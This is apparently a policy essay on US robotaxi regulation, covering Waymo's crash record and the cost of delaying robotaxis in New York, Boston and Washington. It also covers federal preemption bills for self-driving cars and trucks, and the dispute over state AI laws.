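Texas and Tennessee do not let their cities refuse robotaxis. New York, Boston and Washington stayed closed to them in 2026, mainly because the rules there require a human driver in the car. Keeping robotaxis out protects drivers' jobs and has spared these cities incidents like the one in Austin, where a robotaxi blocked an ambulance. But if robotaxis crash as rarely as Waymo's record suggests, it also means some people get hurt in crashes that robotaxis would have avoided.

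### New York: a state law and a city permit

New York State requires drivers to keep at least one hand on the steering wheel, except in approved tests with a licensed driver at the controls, so the legislature would have to change the law before anyone could run a driverless taxi. New York City's transportation department says a company needs both city and state approval even to test self-driving cars there (Khalifeh, 2026, *Are Tesla's Cybercabs racing past NYC regulators?*). To carry paying passengers, a company would also have to satisfy the Taxi and Limousine Commission, which regulates ride-hailing in the city.

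In August 2025 New York let Waymo test eight cars, with a driver behind the wheel and no passengers. The pilot had no reported crashes (Nessen, 2026, *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?*). The permit expired in March 2026.

A company can avoid the permit by keeping a person in charge of the driving. In September 2026, New Yorkers saw Tesla's Cybercabs in Manhattan and Brooklyn, which Tesla had not told the city's transportation department about. The department said Tesla needed no permit because someone in the driver's seat was supervising the software.

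Governor Kathy Hochul's January 2026 budget would have let cities outside New York City, such as Buffalo and Albany, opt into driverless pilots, for which each company would pay $1 million. She dropped the plan in February, before lawmakers had formally considered it. Jefferson (2026), in *Waymo-Backed Group Wrangles Big Names to Sell Albany on Self-Driving Cars*, credits labor unions, safety advocates and a drivers' group backed by Uber with defeating it. Popa (2026), in *New York City has defeated Waymo*, also names Mayor Zohran Mamdani and the taxi lobby among Waymo's opponents in the city. Because the plan let each city decide, dropping it denied that choice to any city that wanted robotaxis.

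Two Bronx legislators have introduced a bill to ban robotaxis. Waymo is funding an opposing group, A Better Road Forward, which launched in September. Its advisers include a former state motor vehicles commissioner and a former City Council speaker. When the group launched, no company had approval to run a driverless service anywhere in the state.

### Washington and Boston

Washington has no state government above it, so the District of Columbia's council writes the vehicle laws that a state legislature would write elsewhere, although Congress can override them. District law requires a driver in every self-driving car. A 2026 bill from Councilmember Charles Allen would replace that rule with a permit system, a cap on the number of vehicles and a tax on every mile they travel. The council's transportation committee held a hearing on the bill on July 13. The bill will lapse if the council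 does not pass it before its two-year session ends, around the end of December.

The tax would be 15 cents a mile, according to Axios' *Future of Mobility* (2026), and is meant to limit how much empty cars circle in search of riders. A fleet that drove 18 million miles a year would pay $2.7 million. The revenue would go partly to a fund for workers and partly to the regional transit agency. The Eno Center for Transportation reports that robotaxi companies at the hearing generally supported the bill but objected to the cap and the tax. The local Teamsters union, which represents professional drivers, opposed the bill.

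A 2016 executive order by the governor allows self-driving tests in Massachusetts under agreements with the state and the cities where the cars drive. After Waymo sent human-driven cars to map Boston's streets in 2025, city councilors proposed an ordinance that would require a study of robotaxis' effects and a human safety operator in every self-driving car. Their main concern was the livelihoods of ride-hailing drivers. In the state legislature, some bills would permit driverless cars and others would require a human aboard. The state could override whatever Boston adopts, as Texas did with Austin's ride-hailing rules.

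### Jobs, traffic and guide dogs

The threat to jobs is probably the most powerful objection in all three cities. New York has nearly 120,000 for-hire vehicles. Bhairavi Desai, who leads the city's Taxi Workers Alliance, called robotaxis "an actual existential threat to the idea of this job at all" (Nessen, 2026, *War over robotaxis in NYC heats up after retracted Waymo report*). A City Journal opinion piece opposing the restrictions also treats jobs as the main reason the cars remain illegal in New York.

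This concern is hard to separate from the protection of existing businesses. Taxi companies fought Uber a decade ago, and Uber now has its own market to defend. Axios reports that Uber is pushing for laws requiring networks that mix robotaxis with human drivers, to keep Waymo from getting too far ahead. At the Washington hearing, Uber and Lyft asked for language explicitly allowing robotaxis on their networks, but Waymo and Tesla thought the language was unnecessary. In New York, Uber reported $10.3 million in lobbying spending in the first half of 2026, compared with Waymo's $1.1 million (Jefferson, 2026, *Uber and Waymo Have Spent More Than $15M This Year*). Most of Uber's money went to a campaign about car insurance, so these totals do not show that it outspent Waymo on robotaxis.

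The main evidence on congestion is *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?*, a report from Hunter College and the advocacy group Open Plans. It argues that replacing an Uber or Lyft with a robotaxi would increase driving, because a robotaxi that cannot find parking has to keep moving while it waits for its next passenger. Robotaxis might also draw people off the subway, a risk that the journalist David Zipper raised in Streetsblog NYC (2026). These are good reasons for a mileage tax or a limit on cars in crowded districts, but weaker reasons for a ban, since the city already lets human drivers cruise the same streets for fares.

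Disabled people have argued on both sides. A robotaxi would not refuse blind passengers who have guide dogs, as some drivers do. But at the Washington hearing, other witnesses feared that robotaxis would be as inaccessible as ride-hailing is now unless the law required them to serve people with a range of disabilities.

Opponents also object on safety grounds, the only one of their objections that can be tested with crash data. They cite the school bus incidents in Austin and a Waymo that struck a child near a California school.

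### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82 percent. The figures include every crash involving a Waymo in which anyone was hurt, regardless of who was at fault.

Waymo's researchers calculate the human crash rate from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the same counties. They leave out freeways, give more weight to the neighborhoods where Waymo drives most, and adjust for the roughly 32 percent of injury crashes that people never report to the police. The method comes from peer-reviewed papers by the company's own staff, such as *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covered 56.7 million miles.

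Waymo's rates imply about 182 injury crashes, compared with about 1,023 for human drivers over the same distance. A standard 95 percent confidence interval for counts of this size puts the reduction between about 79 and 85 percent. For crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, the rates imply three for Waymo and 58 for human drivers, a reduction of 95 percent with an interval of about 85 to 99 percent. These intervals account only for chance in Waymo's crash count, not for any error in the human benchmark.

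The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by auto insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the reports that companies filed with NHTSA from 2021 to 2024 and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They counted 64 such crashes involving driverless Waymos over about 50 million miles. The rate was 68 percent lower than for human drivers, and 81 percent lower for injury crashes, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The overall crash rate was 76 percent lower in Phoenix and 35 percent lower in San Francisco, but 4 percent higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

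Insurance claims support the same conclusion. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes a study of 25.3 million miles driven by Waymo's cars, which found 88 percent fewer property-damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims than for human drivers overall. The reductions were almost as large compared with people driving recent models, so the newness of Waymo's cars probably explains little of the difference. This study is less independent than IIHS's because the insurer Swiss Re carried it out with Waymo.

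Both checks still rely on Waymo's mileage figures. No other robotaxi company publishes its driverless mileage, so nobody outside those companies can calculate their crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage. Its results are consistent with Waymo having fewer crashes at intersections and fewer that involve no other vehicle, but the method cannot show whether any company crashes less often overall.

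### Which human drivers to compare

The average human driver is sometimes drunk, tired or on the phone, but a robotaxi in Manhattan would often replace a professional driver, who may be safer. In July 2026, Hunter College researchers claimed that Waymo's rate of crashes causing death or serious injury was 1.5 times that of New York's for-hire vehicles.

Their claim rested on three Waymo crashes. In one, according to the newsletter Changing Lanes, a Tesla traveling at 98 miles an hour hit a line of stopped cars and killed someone in a car that then bumped a Waymo. The researchers retracted the comparison, citing problems with the city's crash data. Their revised version found that Waymo had 62 percent fewer injury crashes than New York's for-hire vehicles and 87 percent fewer serious or fatal ones. Professional drivers therefore seem to be a tougher comparison, but one in which Waymo still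 does much better. The revised figures compare Waymo's driving in other cities with professionals' driving in New York, so differences between the cities' streets may explain some of the gap.

The weather is a larger gap for Boston and New York, because none of the five areas gets much snow. Freeways, where California's regulators found problems in November, are missing too. The benchmark also cannot adjust for the time of day, which may work against Waymo. If its cars drive late at night more often than the average motorist, they face more danger than the benchmark reflects. *Waymo research* (Awan, 2026) describes two new company studies of how risk varies from mile to mile.

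It is also too early to say how much robotaxis reduce deaths. Americans suffer roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, so average drivers would have had about three over Waymo's 271 million miles. With so few expected, one or two unlucky crashes could change the result. Waymo says it has not driven enough to assess fatalities separately, although it called the safety data "unequivocal" in a September post (Waymo).

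### What a year of delay costs

If a city keeps robotaxis out for a year, the number of injury crashes it could have avoided is the human crash rate minus the robotaxi rate, multiplied by the miles the robotaxis would have driven. On Waymo's figures, the difference in rates is 3.77 − 0.67 = 3.10 injury crashes per million miles.

Austin gives a plausible mileage for a city where the service is new. Waymo opened there to the public in March 2025 and had driven 3.22 million miles in the city by June of that year, according to the trade site EVMagz. A year later the total was 21.06 million, so the cars drove about 17.8 million miles in between. The estimate for one year's delay is then

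17.8 × 3.10 ≈ 55 injury crashes.

Waymo opened in Atlanta in June 2025 and drove 8.6 million miles there in its first year. Over the same year, it drove 50.6 million miles in Los Angeles, where it was already well established.

| Size of service | Miles in the year | Injury crashes avoided, on Waymo's figures | If the true benefit is half as large | If there is no benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 27 | 13 | 0 |
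| Austin | 17.8 million | 55 | 28 | 0 |
| Los Angeles | 50.6 million | 157 | 78 | 0 |

Most of these crashes would cause minor injuries. At Austin's mileage, robotaxis would prevent between three and four serious or fatal crashes a year.

The effect of waiting also depends on how dangerous the city's roads already are. Waymo's injury rate is fairly similar everywhere, but human drivers' rate is 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. With Austin's mileage, waiting would mean about 25 more crashes in a city whose drivers resembled Phoenix's and about 108 more in one whose drivers resembled San Francisco's. New York may be nearer the lower figure if robotaxis there mostly replace professional drivers. With the 62 percent reduction from the revised Hunter report, the estimate of 55 falls to roughly 20.

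All of these estimates assume that each robotaxi mile replaces a mile that somebody else would have driven. If only a share *s* of them do, the number of injury crashes avoided is

miles in millions × (3.77*s* − 0.67)

With *s* at one half, the Austin estimate drops from 55 to about 22. If *s* is below 18 percent, robotaxis would add injuries, because people would mostly be leaving trains and buses or making extra trips. A crash in a robotaxi that replaced a subway trip is an additional crash, even if the city's total driving has barely grown. Waymo therefore uses the wrong test when it argues that it would have to increase total driving by more than 80 percent to cancel its safety benefit.

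A growing fleet that starts a year late may stay a year behind, so the city could eventually lose a year of driving by the later, larger fleet. But Waymo has a limited number of cars, and the ones that Boston turns away may go to Nashville and prevent crashes there. That would reduce the country's loss but not Boston's.

### The case for going second

Allen sees a strategic advantage in Washington being a "second mover", a city that learns from the places where robotaxis arrived first. Washington avoided Cruise by waiting, and it could copy California's new rules on stalled cars and emergency zones into its first permit.

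But a city doesn't learn anything just by waiting. The District commissioned a study of robotaxi rules elsewhere. *State of U.S. Automated Vehicle Policy* (Buckley, Wu and colleagues, 2026) was published in April, but it mostly reflects work published through March 2025, several months before Waymo's cars began passing school buses in Austin. Many lessons also reach every city at once. When Waymo corrects its software, a city that already has the cars gets the correction as soon as one that waited.

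A delay can reduce total injuries only if it makes later robotaxis safer than they would otherwise have been. Suppose waiting a year leads to 55 injury crashes that robotaxis would have avoided, and what the city learns in that year lets it cut Waymo's injury crashes by a quarter. That is a large effect for a set of local rules, but it would prevent only about 0.17 crashes per million miles, because Waymo's rate is already low. Waymo would have to drive about 330 million miles in the city to offset the 55 crashes, which would take more than 18 years at Austin's mileage.

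Delay is easier to justify for a company with a worse safety record. If a robotaxi crashed as often as the average driver, waiting would cause no additional injuries, and any improvement during the delay would be a gain. If it crashed more often, waiting would prevent injuries from the first day. Sam Schwartz, the former city traffic commissioner who leads the Hunter program, told Nessen that Waymo was "behaving very well right now" but asked whether ten competing companies would all do the same. Only Waymo publishes its mileage, so a city has no good way to judge the others.

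Waiting could also prevent more injuries than it causes if robotaxis do serious harm that doesn't appear in crash data, such as by delaying ambulances and fire engines. At Austin's mileage, those delays would have to cause about as much harm as three or four serious crashes a year to cancel the robotaxis' safety benefit. That is possible, but there is no national count of patients harmed this way. Snow could also cancel the benefit if the cars drove much worse in it and the company kept them on the road.

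Each of these conditions is a reason to refuse particular companies or uses. New York's law shuts out Waymo along with companies that have published no mileage. Open Plans recommends requiring companies to compare their records with those of professional drivers before they can get a license. Waymo would probably pass that test on the group's own revised figures.

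## Congress and a national rule for self-driving vehicles

Congress could allow robotaxis in New York, Boston and Washington by overriding the laws that keep them out. It could also take away the permit system that California used to suspend Cruise in 2023 and to restrict Waymo in 2026. Members of Congress have proposed national rules for self-driving vehicles since 2017 and have argued mostly about how much state and local law those rules should override. No such bill had become law by early December 2026.

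### When the driver is part of the vehicle

The old division between federal control of design and state control of operation works for human drivers because a state can change how people drive without changing their cars. When software drives the car, a rule about driving also regulates what the company builds.

A state can make it an offense to drive past a stopped school bus, and test people's eyesight and knowledge before licensing them, without affecting how Honda designs a car. If the state refused to let a robotaxi carry passengers until its maker showed that the software recognizes a stopped school bus and waits for it, the state would call this a driving test. But the manufacturer could fairly call it a design standard, because the car can pass only if its cameras, computers and software are good enough, and the company runs similar software everywhere.

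If a state required driving software to pass a school bus test before deployment, the state would probably win a legal challenge under current law, because NHTSA has no standard for how the software should treat a school bus. If NHTSA adopted one, the 1966 vehicle safety act would require the state's test to be identical, and the state might lose its power to demand proof of safe driving in advance. It could still fine a company whose car passed a stopped school bus, because the law against doing so applies to every driver.

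California's freeway order against Waymo raises the same difficulty. The order concerns which roads the cars may use, which states have traditionally decided, but Waymo must show that its software reliably recognizes construction zones to get the order lifted.

State and local governments and the self-driving industry both accept the old division in principle. In the National Governors Association's joint letter, *State, Territory, and Local Governments Urge Congress to Preserve Roadway Authority*, groups representing governors, legislators, mayors, counties and state transportation officials agree that the federal government should regulate a vehicle's "design, construction, and performance". They claim the rules of the road for themselves, whether a person or a computer is driving. *Hit the Road, Mac* (Farrah, 2026), Senate testimony for the self-driving industry's trade association, assigns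 the same three things to the federal government. The two sides disagree about what "performance" covers when the vehicle is also the driver. It could be limited to physical abilities, such as how quickly the car can stop, or also include driving decisions, such as whether to stop.

### What NHTSA can do now

Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so NHTSA does not approve them before they go on the road. Its standards cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags, and a car that meets them needs no federal permission to drive itself. Waymo's cars have steering wheels and pedals and meet these standards, so the company never had to show NHTSA in advance that its software drives well enough.

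A company needs NHTSA's permission to leave out equipment that a federal standard requires, such as a steering wheel, but not to replace the driver with an automated system. NHTSA can exempt a manufacturer from a standard for up to 2,500 vehicles a year. On July 30, 2026, it granted such an exemption to Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, whose vehicle has no steering wheel or pedals. Fischer (2026), in *Green Lights and Red Flags*, reports that the exemption lasts two years and comes with a new form of federal oversight. An exemption covers only federal standards, so Zoox still needs a permit in any state that requires one.

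The limit allows Zoox up to 5,000 vehicles over the two years, slightly more than the 4,488 driverless cars that Waymo recalled in November. The limit is a much bigger obstacle for a company such as Tesla, which wants to mass-produce a car without manual controls. In June, NHTSA proposed to drop the brake-pedal requirement for driverless cars but keep its braking performance standards unchanged, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). If the agency finishes that rule and others like it, a car without pedals may no longer need an exemption.

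NHTSA has stronger powers once vehicles are on the road. It can demand records, investigate and order a recall if it finds a safety defect. But Waymo's recalls over school buses and construction zones both came after its cars had repeatedly mishandled them in traffic.

NHTSA now plans its first standards for driving behavior. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, told Bloomberg in July that the agency would identify "behavioral competencies" and tests to measure them, and that he aimed to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. The U.S. Department of Transportation repeated the promise of competency standards on September 3 in *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*. NHTSA is also funding a three-year, $5 million project with an affiliate of the engineering body SAE to develop performance standards. Advocates for Highway and Auto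 Safety warned that this project should not replace binding federal rules, according to the Eno Center for Transportation.

The choice between a voluntary industry standard and a formal NHTSA standard also affects states. A voluntary standard displaces no state law, but a formal one would trigger the preemption clause of the 1966 act without a new vote in Congress. Preemption could do harm if the federal test were badly designed. Waymo's cars, for example, had a fault in which they stopped correctly for school buses and then drove on. A federal test that ended when the car stopped would have missed the problem, and a state regulator might have been unable to require a longer test.

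### What the bills would displace

The table compares two bills from 2017 with two from 2026. The 2017 House bill and the 2026 car bill are both called the SELF DRIVE Act.

| Bill | State and local law it would displace | What it would preserve | Federal rule in its place | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SELF DRIVE Act (House, 2017) | Rules on design, construction or performance, unless identical to a federal standard | Powers such as registration, licensing, insurance and traffic law | Safety assessments that manufacturers send to NHTSA | Passed the House, then expired |
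| AV START Act (Senate, 2017) | Rules on design, construction or performance in nine broad subject areas | Lawsuits for damages, but only "subject to" the preemption clause | Safety evaluation reports by manufacturers | Expired without a Senate vote |
| SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 | Full or partial bans on selling or introducing a vehicle that has a safety case; state crash-reporting rules | Traffic law, registration, inspections, congestion management, insurance and lawsuits for damages, among others | A safety case by the manufacturer; national crash and mileage reports | Approved by a House subcommittee, 12–11 |
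| BUILD America 250 Act (2026), trucks only | Stricter state safety rules that the Department of Transportation finds useless, incompatible or too burdensome | Every other state rule, and any rule the department has not yet ruled on | A safety case showing that the truck is at least as safe as one with a human driver | Approved by a House committee, 62–2 |

The 2017 Senate bill went furthest. Robohub's *The senate's automated driving bill could squash state authority* (2017), by the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, pointed out that the nine subject areas in the bill's preemption clause included a vehicle's capabilities and how it accounts for traffic law. Read literally, the clause would have stopped a state from penalizing a self-driving car for speeding. Smith found that it could also have blocked lawsuits. The bill said that nothing in its preemption section would exempt anyone from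 liability, but it made that promise "subject to" the preemption clause, which gave the clause priority. The word "notwithstanding" would have given liability priority instead. Smith acknowledged that the senators might not have intended either result.

The 2026 bill specifies more carefully which powers states keep, but it does not make clear how its limits apply to companies that operate their own vehicles. Bill Sponsor's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026) bars states and cities from prohibiting a manufacturer "in whole or in part" from selling a self-driving vehicle or introducing it into interstate commerce, once the manufacturer has developed a safety case. It does not mention operating the vehicle. Waymo runs its own cars instead of selling them, so it is unclear whether requiring a state permit to carry passengers would count as a prohibition.

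There is a good argument that the clause covers driving on public roads. An existing exception in the same chapter of federal law covers test cars that their makers promise not to sell, and it would be unnecessary if driving those cars on public roads did not count as introducing them into commerce. Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*, a law firm's summary, also describes the clause broadly, as a bar on restricting vehicles that have a safety case. On that reading, California could lose its deployment permits, which are not on the bill's list of preserved powers. Traffic laws are on the list, and New York could argue that its rule about keeping a hand on the steering wheel is a traffic law. The bill might therefore weaken California's supervision of robotaxis while letting New York keep them out. A court might avoid that result by treating New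 York's rule as a ban in disguise, but the bill's text does not settle the question. Washington's proposed cap on the number of robotaxis would have a better chance of surviving, because it could count as congestion management.

The federal replacement is the safety case, a document in which the manufacturer argues, with evidence, that its driving system poses no unreasonable risk. The manufacturer would have to explain how the system handles a list of situations, including school buses and emergency vehicles, and how it complies with state and local traffic law. NHTSA would have until September 30, 2027, to issue a standard requiring a safety case for each version of the software. Covering each version could be useful, because Waymo's school-bus fault was introduced in a software release. But the manufacturer would write the document and submit it only if NHTSA asked, and the agency would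 not have to read it before the cars went into service.

States would also lose the power to require their own reports on serious crashes, but every manufacturer would have to report its mileage to NHTSA each quarter for at least five years. If NHTSA published the figures, outsiders could calculate crash rates for Waymo's competitors for the first time. However, the bill protects confidential business information, so companies might try to keep their mileage private.

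### Trucks

The economic case for a national rule is strongest for trucks. Aurora, a self-driving truck company, runs between Fort Worth and Phoenix, through Texas, New Mexico and Arizona. Any of the three states could prevent driverless trips along the full route by requiring a driver on board, and much of the cost would fall on shippers and customers in the other two. A ban on robotaxis in Boston, by contrast, mostly affects residents of that city.

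State laws requiring a human driver in self-driving trucks are mostly just a threat so far. Jenkins (2026), in *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules*, reports that the governors of California and Colorado have each twice vetoed such bills, and that similar bills failed in 2025 in Delaware, Indiana, Maryland and Texas. Representative Vince Fong, a California Republican, counts 35 states that allow companies to test or deploy self-driving trucks.

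Fong's bill, U.S. Congress' *AMERICA DRIVES Act* (2025), targeted state laws requiring a person in a self-driving truck. The House transportation committee put parts of his plan into the BUILD America 250 Act, a $580 billion highway bill, but chose a narrower way to override state laws. Under a law that already covers ordinary trucks, the Department of Transportation can set aside a state safety rule that is stricter than the federal one if the rule has no safety benefit, is incompatible with federal regulation or unreasonably burdens interstate commerce. The highway bill would confirm that this power extends to self-driving trucks.

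Rep. Fong's office probably overstates the result when it describes it as a federal framework over state laws that require human drivers. Sidley's *The BUILD America 250 Act* notes that a trucking company could not sue under this law to strike down a state rule, because only the department can make the finding. The department has seldom made such findings. Its best-known one, in 2018, displaced California's meal and rest break rules for truckers, and a federal appeals court upheld it by deferring to the department's reading of the statute. The Supreme Court ended that kind of deference in 2024, so a similar decision would be harder to defend now.

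The committee also made concessions to people worried about jobs and safety. *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) lists several. A person would have to ride in any self-driving vehicle that carries hazardous materials or mainly carries children. Remote drivers would need the right licenses and have to work in the United States, and their time monitoring trucks would count toward the legal limit on driving hours. When no human is driving, the manufacturer would take on the driver's legal duties, which should make it easier for injured people to know whom to sue.

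The exception for school buses is hard to reconcile with the rest of the bill, which, as Sidley points out, would already require a manufacturer to show that its vehicle was at least as safe as one with a human driver. But a school bus driver also watches the children and can get them out in a fire, so there are reasons to want an adult aboard even if the software drives perfectly.

### National uniformity and state control

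Supporters of a national rule point first to road deaths. Farrah's testimony cites more than 39,000 in the United States in 2024. If other companies can match Waymo's safety record, states that keep self-driving vehicles out are accepting crashes they could avoid. Farrah counts only 26 states with laws that allow deployment. The industry's proposals would keep NHTSA's powers to investigate and recall, and the companies say they would still obey state traffic laws. Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, blames a patchwork of "inconsistent and often conflicting regulations" for slowing the technology, according to the committee's *Chairman Cruz*.

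Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy wants to go further. In a July letter to Congress that Fischer quotes, he asked for a voluntary pilot program "with preemptive authority" over state laws and for an end to "restrictive deployment caps". He also proposed mandatory safety management systems and national data-sharing.

The complaint about a patchwork of state rules is weaker than the argument about deaths. Farrah's testimony gives no example of two state rules that one vehicle design could not satisfy together, and Waymo had expanded to 11 cities by July under quite different state permit systems. A state requirement for a human driver is a more serious obstacle. A national standard for sensors and software would not remove it, so Congress would have to override the state's decision about who may drive on its roads.

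In their letter, the state and local governments ask Congress to preserve their power to "act decisively against imminent public safety hazards". California used such a power within a week after Waymo's cars drove into freeway construction zones. The governments also warn that preemption could create uncertainty about existing public safety laws, and the 2017 dispute over speeding tickets suggests that this worry is reasonable. Their claim that states are well positioned to welcome self-driving vehicles without more preemption is less persuasive, since several states have kept the vehicles out.

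Safety groups and many Democrats object that the SELF DRIVE Act would limit state law too early. The limit would apply as soon as a manufacturer had developed its safety case, possibly before NHTSA had finished its own rule. Federal law would then cap what states could demand, while the federal minimum depended on the manufacturer's own judgment. These critics do not necessarily oppose national standards, and Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety wants binding ones. Their objection seems right to me, at least until NHTSA has a tested standard of its own.

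The Teamsters want a trained person in every self-driving truck, arguing that emergencies call for human judgment. They also call the trucks an "existential threat to the livelihoods" of their members. In August they sued California's DMV over its new rules, alleging that it had not properly weighed the economic effects. Farrah cites a federally funded study that found self-driving trucks would add up to 35,000 jobs a year on average and that most scenarios would not lead to layoffs of truckers. But that study dates from 2021 and covers long-haul trucking, so it does not address the effects on Uber drivers.

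### Why no bill has passed

The 2017 effort came closest, because the House passed its bill. Representative Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, introduced a substantially different bill with a similar title in the 2021–22 Congress, but the House took no action on it, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2026). He tried again in February 2026 with Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat, but she withdrew her sponsorship before the subcommittee vote on February 10 and voted no. Legis1's *House Markup Hearing Advances 12 Auto Safety Bills* describes the 12–11 result as a party-line vote. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reports concerns about preemption and insufficient data, though Dingell still predicted that a bipartisan law would eventually pass.

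A compromise has been harder to reach because two House committees split responsibility for self-driving vehicles. The transportation committee, which handles the operation of commercial trucks, reached a deal in May. The Energy and Commerce Committee, which handles vehicle safety, left self-driving cars out of its part of the highway bill because it had no agreement on them.

The truck provisions then stalled for reasons that had little to do with self-driving trucks. Bloomberg Government's *Highway Bill in Limbo Over EV Fees, Rail Safety, Senate Timing* (2026) describes disputes over a rail safety amendment and highway funding. The Senate had not released its own text by August. Congress extended existing funding until December 11, which Kimble (2026), writing for a Wisconsin road builders' association, said would delay the five-year bill until at least winter. The transportation committee's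 chairman, Sam Graves, still wanted to pass it before this Congress ends, according to AASHTO Journal's *House Passes Senate CR to Extend Federal Gov’t Funding*. No House floor vote on either 2026 bill had been reported by early December, and both will expire on January 3, 2027, unless Congress passes them.

According to the Eno Center, neither party has settled its position on labor or state preemption, and members of Congress had little to gain from a divisive vote before the midterm elections. This explanation is more convincing than that of Carney (2026), whose opinion column *Why are trial lawyers blocking robot cars?* calls the lawyers who profit from car accidents the biggest obstacle to safer cars. Lawyers do have a financial interest in the outcome, but the 2026 bills preserve most lawsuits, and the recorded disputes are mainly about preemption, data and jobs.

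The companies can also keep growing without a new law. They already sell rides in Texas, Arizona and Florida, and NHTSA can grant exemptions and rewrite the brake-pedal rule on its own. That gives the industry less reason to accept a compromise with requirements such as publishing its mileage or keeping a person in some trucks.

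## The dispute over state AI laws

Congress has not agreed on a national rule for AI models either. A model is the trained core of an AI system, and a chatbot or an agent is a model with ordinary software around it. The leading proposals resemble the old split between vehicle design and operation. The federal government would regulate development, meaning how companies make models, and the states would regulate deployment, meaning how people and businesses use them. Since 2025, federal officials have tried to displace state AI laws through a moratorium, lawsuits, and bills that would offer federal safety rules in exchange. By early December 2026, Congress had not enacted any of these proposals.

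### A moratorium and an executive order

In May 2025, the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states and cities from enforcing most AI-specific laws for ten years. The bill contained no federal rules to replace them. Senate procedure limits budget bills to spending and revenue, so the Senate's version tied the moratorium to federal broadband money. Governors and state attorneys general, many of them Republicans, objected, as did child-safety groups. A compromise to shorten the moratorium to five years collapsed, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill. Fewer senators opposed the moratorium than the vote implies, because supporters such as Senator Ted Cruz voted to remove it once they had lost.

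President Trump tried again without Congress by signing an executive order on December 11, 2025. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the order told the attorney general to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. States whose AI laws the administration considered "onerous" would also lose access to part of a federal broadband program. Alan Butler, who leads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), replied that the president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws. He is right, since an instruction to federal officials does not displace a state statute. But a state may still change its law to avoid a lawsuit or the loss of a grant.

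Lawsuits may have helped push Colorado to rewrite its AI law. The state's 2024 AI Act was meant to prevent discrimination by automated systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or an apartment. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over it. The legislature replaced the act before any court ruled, and Governor Jared Polis signed the new version on May 14, 2026. The new law relies mainly on notices to the people affected. The Electronic Privacy Information Center said it removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits were probably not the only cause, because Polis had doubts about the original act when he signed it and the state had already postponed it once.

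The administration also sought help from Congress and from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on deceptive business practices. In a legislative framework published on March 20, 2026, the White House asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard". On July 1, the FTC voted 2–0 to seek comment on a policy statement based on conflict preemption, under which a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted" to the extent that it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC answered that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. A court would decide for itself whether a conflict existed, and a policy statement has less legal weight than a formal rule.

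Even so, states were increasingly regulating AI six months after the executive order, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). At the end of November, Broadband Breakfast was still asking whether the task force or the FTC's theory would produce a court ruling before Congress wrote a statute.

### Two constitutional limits

The December order suggested the task force could argue that state AI laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce between the states, and courts have long inferred from this that states may not discriminate against or unduly burden that commerce, even where Congress has passed no law. An AI company usually offers the same model everywhere, so a California rule about models also affects people in Texas.

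The Supreme Court made this argument harder to win in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs born to sows kept in cages too small to turn around in. Nearly all of the pork sold in California comes from other states, so the law in effect regulated how farmers in states such as Iowa house their sows. The producers argued that a state may not control business outside its borders in this way. The justices unanimously rejected a general rule against such control when a law treats in-state and out-of-state companies alike.

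The producers also argued that the law's burden on commerce clearly exceeded its benefits to Californians. They lost that claim by five votes to four, but the majority divided over the reasons, so a future challenger can still make the argument. A state AI law that required an expensive redesign for little local benefit might fail. A law that requires a company to publish its safety plan would be much easier to defend, because the burden is small and applies equally to developers inside and outside the state.

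Congress has much more power than the task force, but *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018) limits how Congress can use it. In that case, the Supreme Court struck down a 1992 federal law that prohibited states from authorizing sports betting, because Congress cannot give orders to state legislatures. The Court explained that a valid preemption clause must regulate private actors, either by imposing duties on them or by giving them a right to do something subject only to federal rules.

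A federal law worded as an order to states can still be valid if its effect is to give private parties a right. The Airline Deregulation Act, which drone companies could use against local zoning, is worded this way, but the *Murphy* Court treated it as valid because it gave airlines a right to set their own prices and routes. A ban on state AI laws could pass the same test if a court read it as giving developers a federal right to build models. That reading is easier when the same statute sets federal duties for developers. The 2025 moratorium set no such duties, so it would have been more open to challenge, although its defenders could have argued that it gave developers a right to be free from state regulation.

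### State laws on the most capable models

Three states have laws aimed at frontier models, the most capable models, which developers train with very large amounts of computing power. They are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Charlie Bullock compares them in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026). All three require developers to publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, publish information about each new model, and report serious safety incidents. Their publication rules are nearly identical, but Illinois also requires independent audits.

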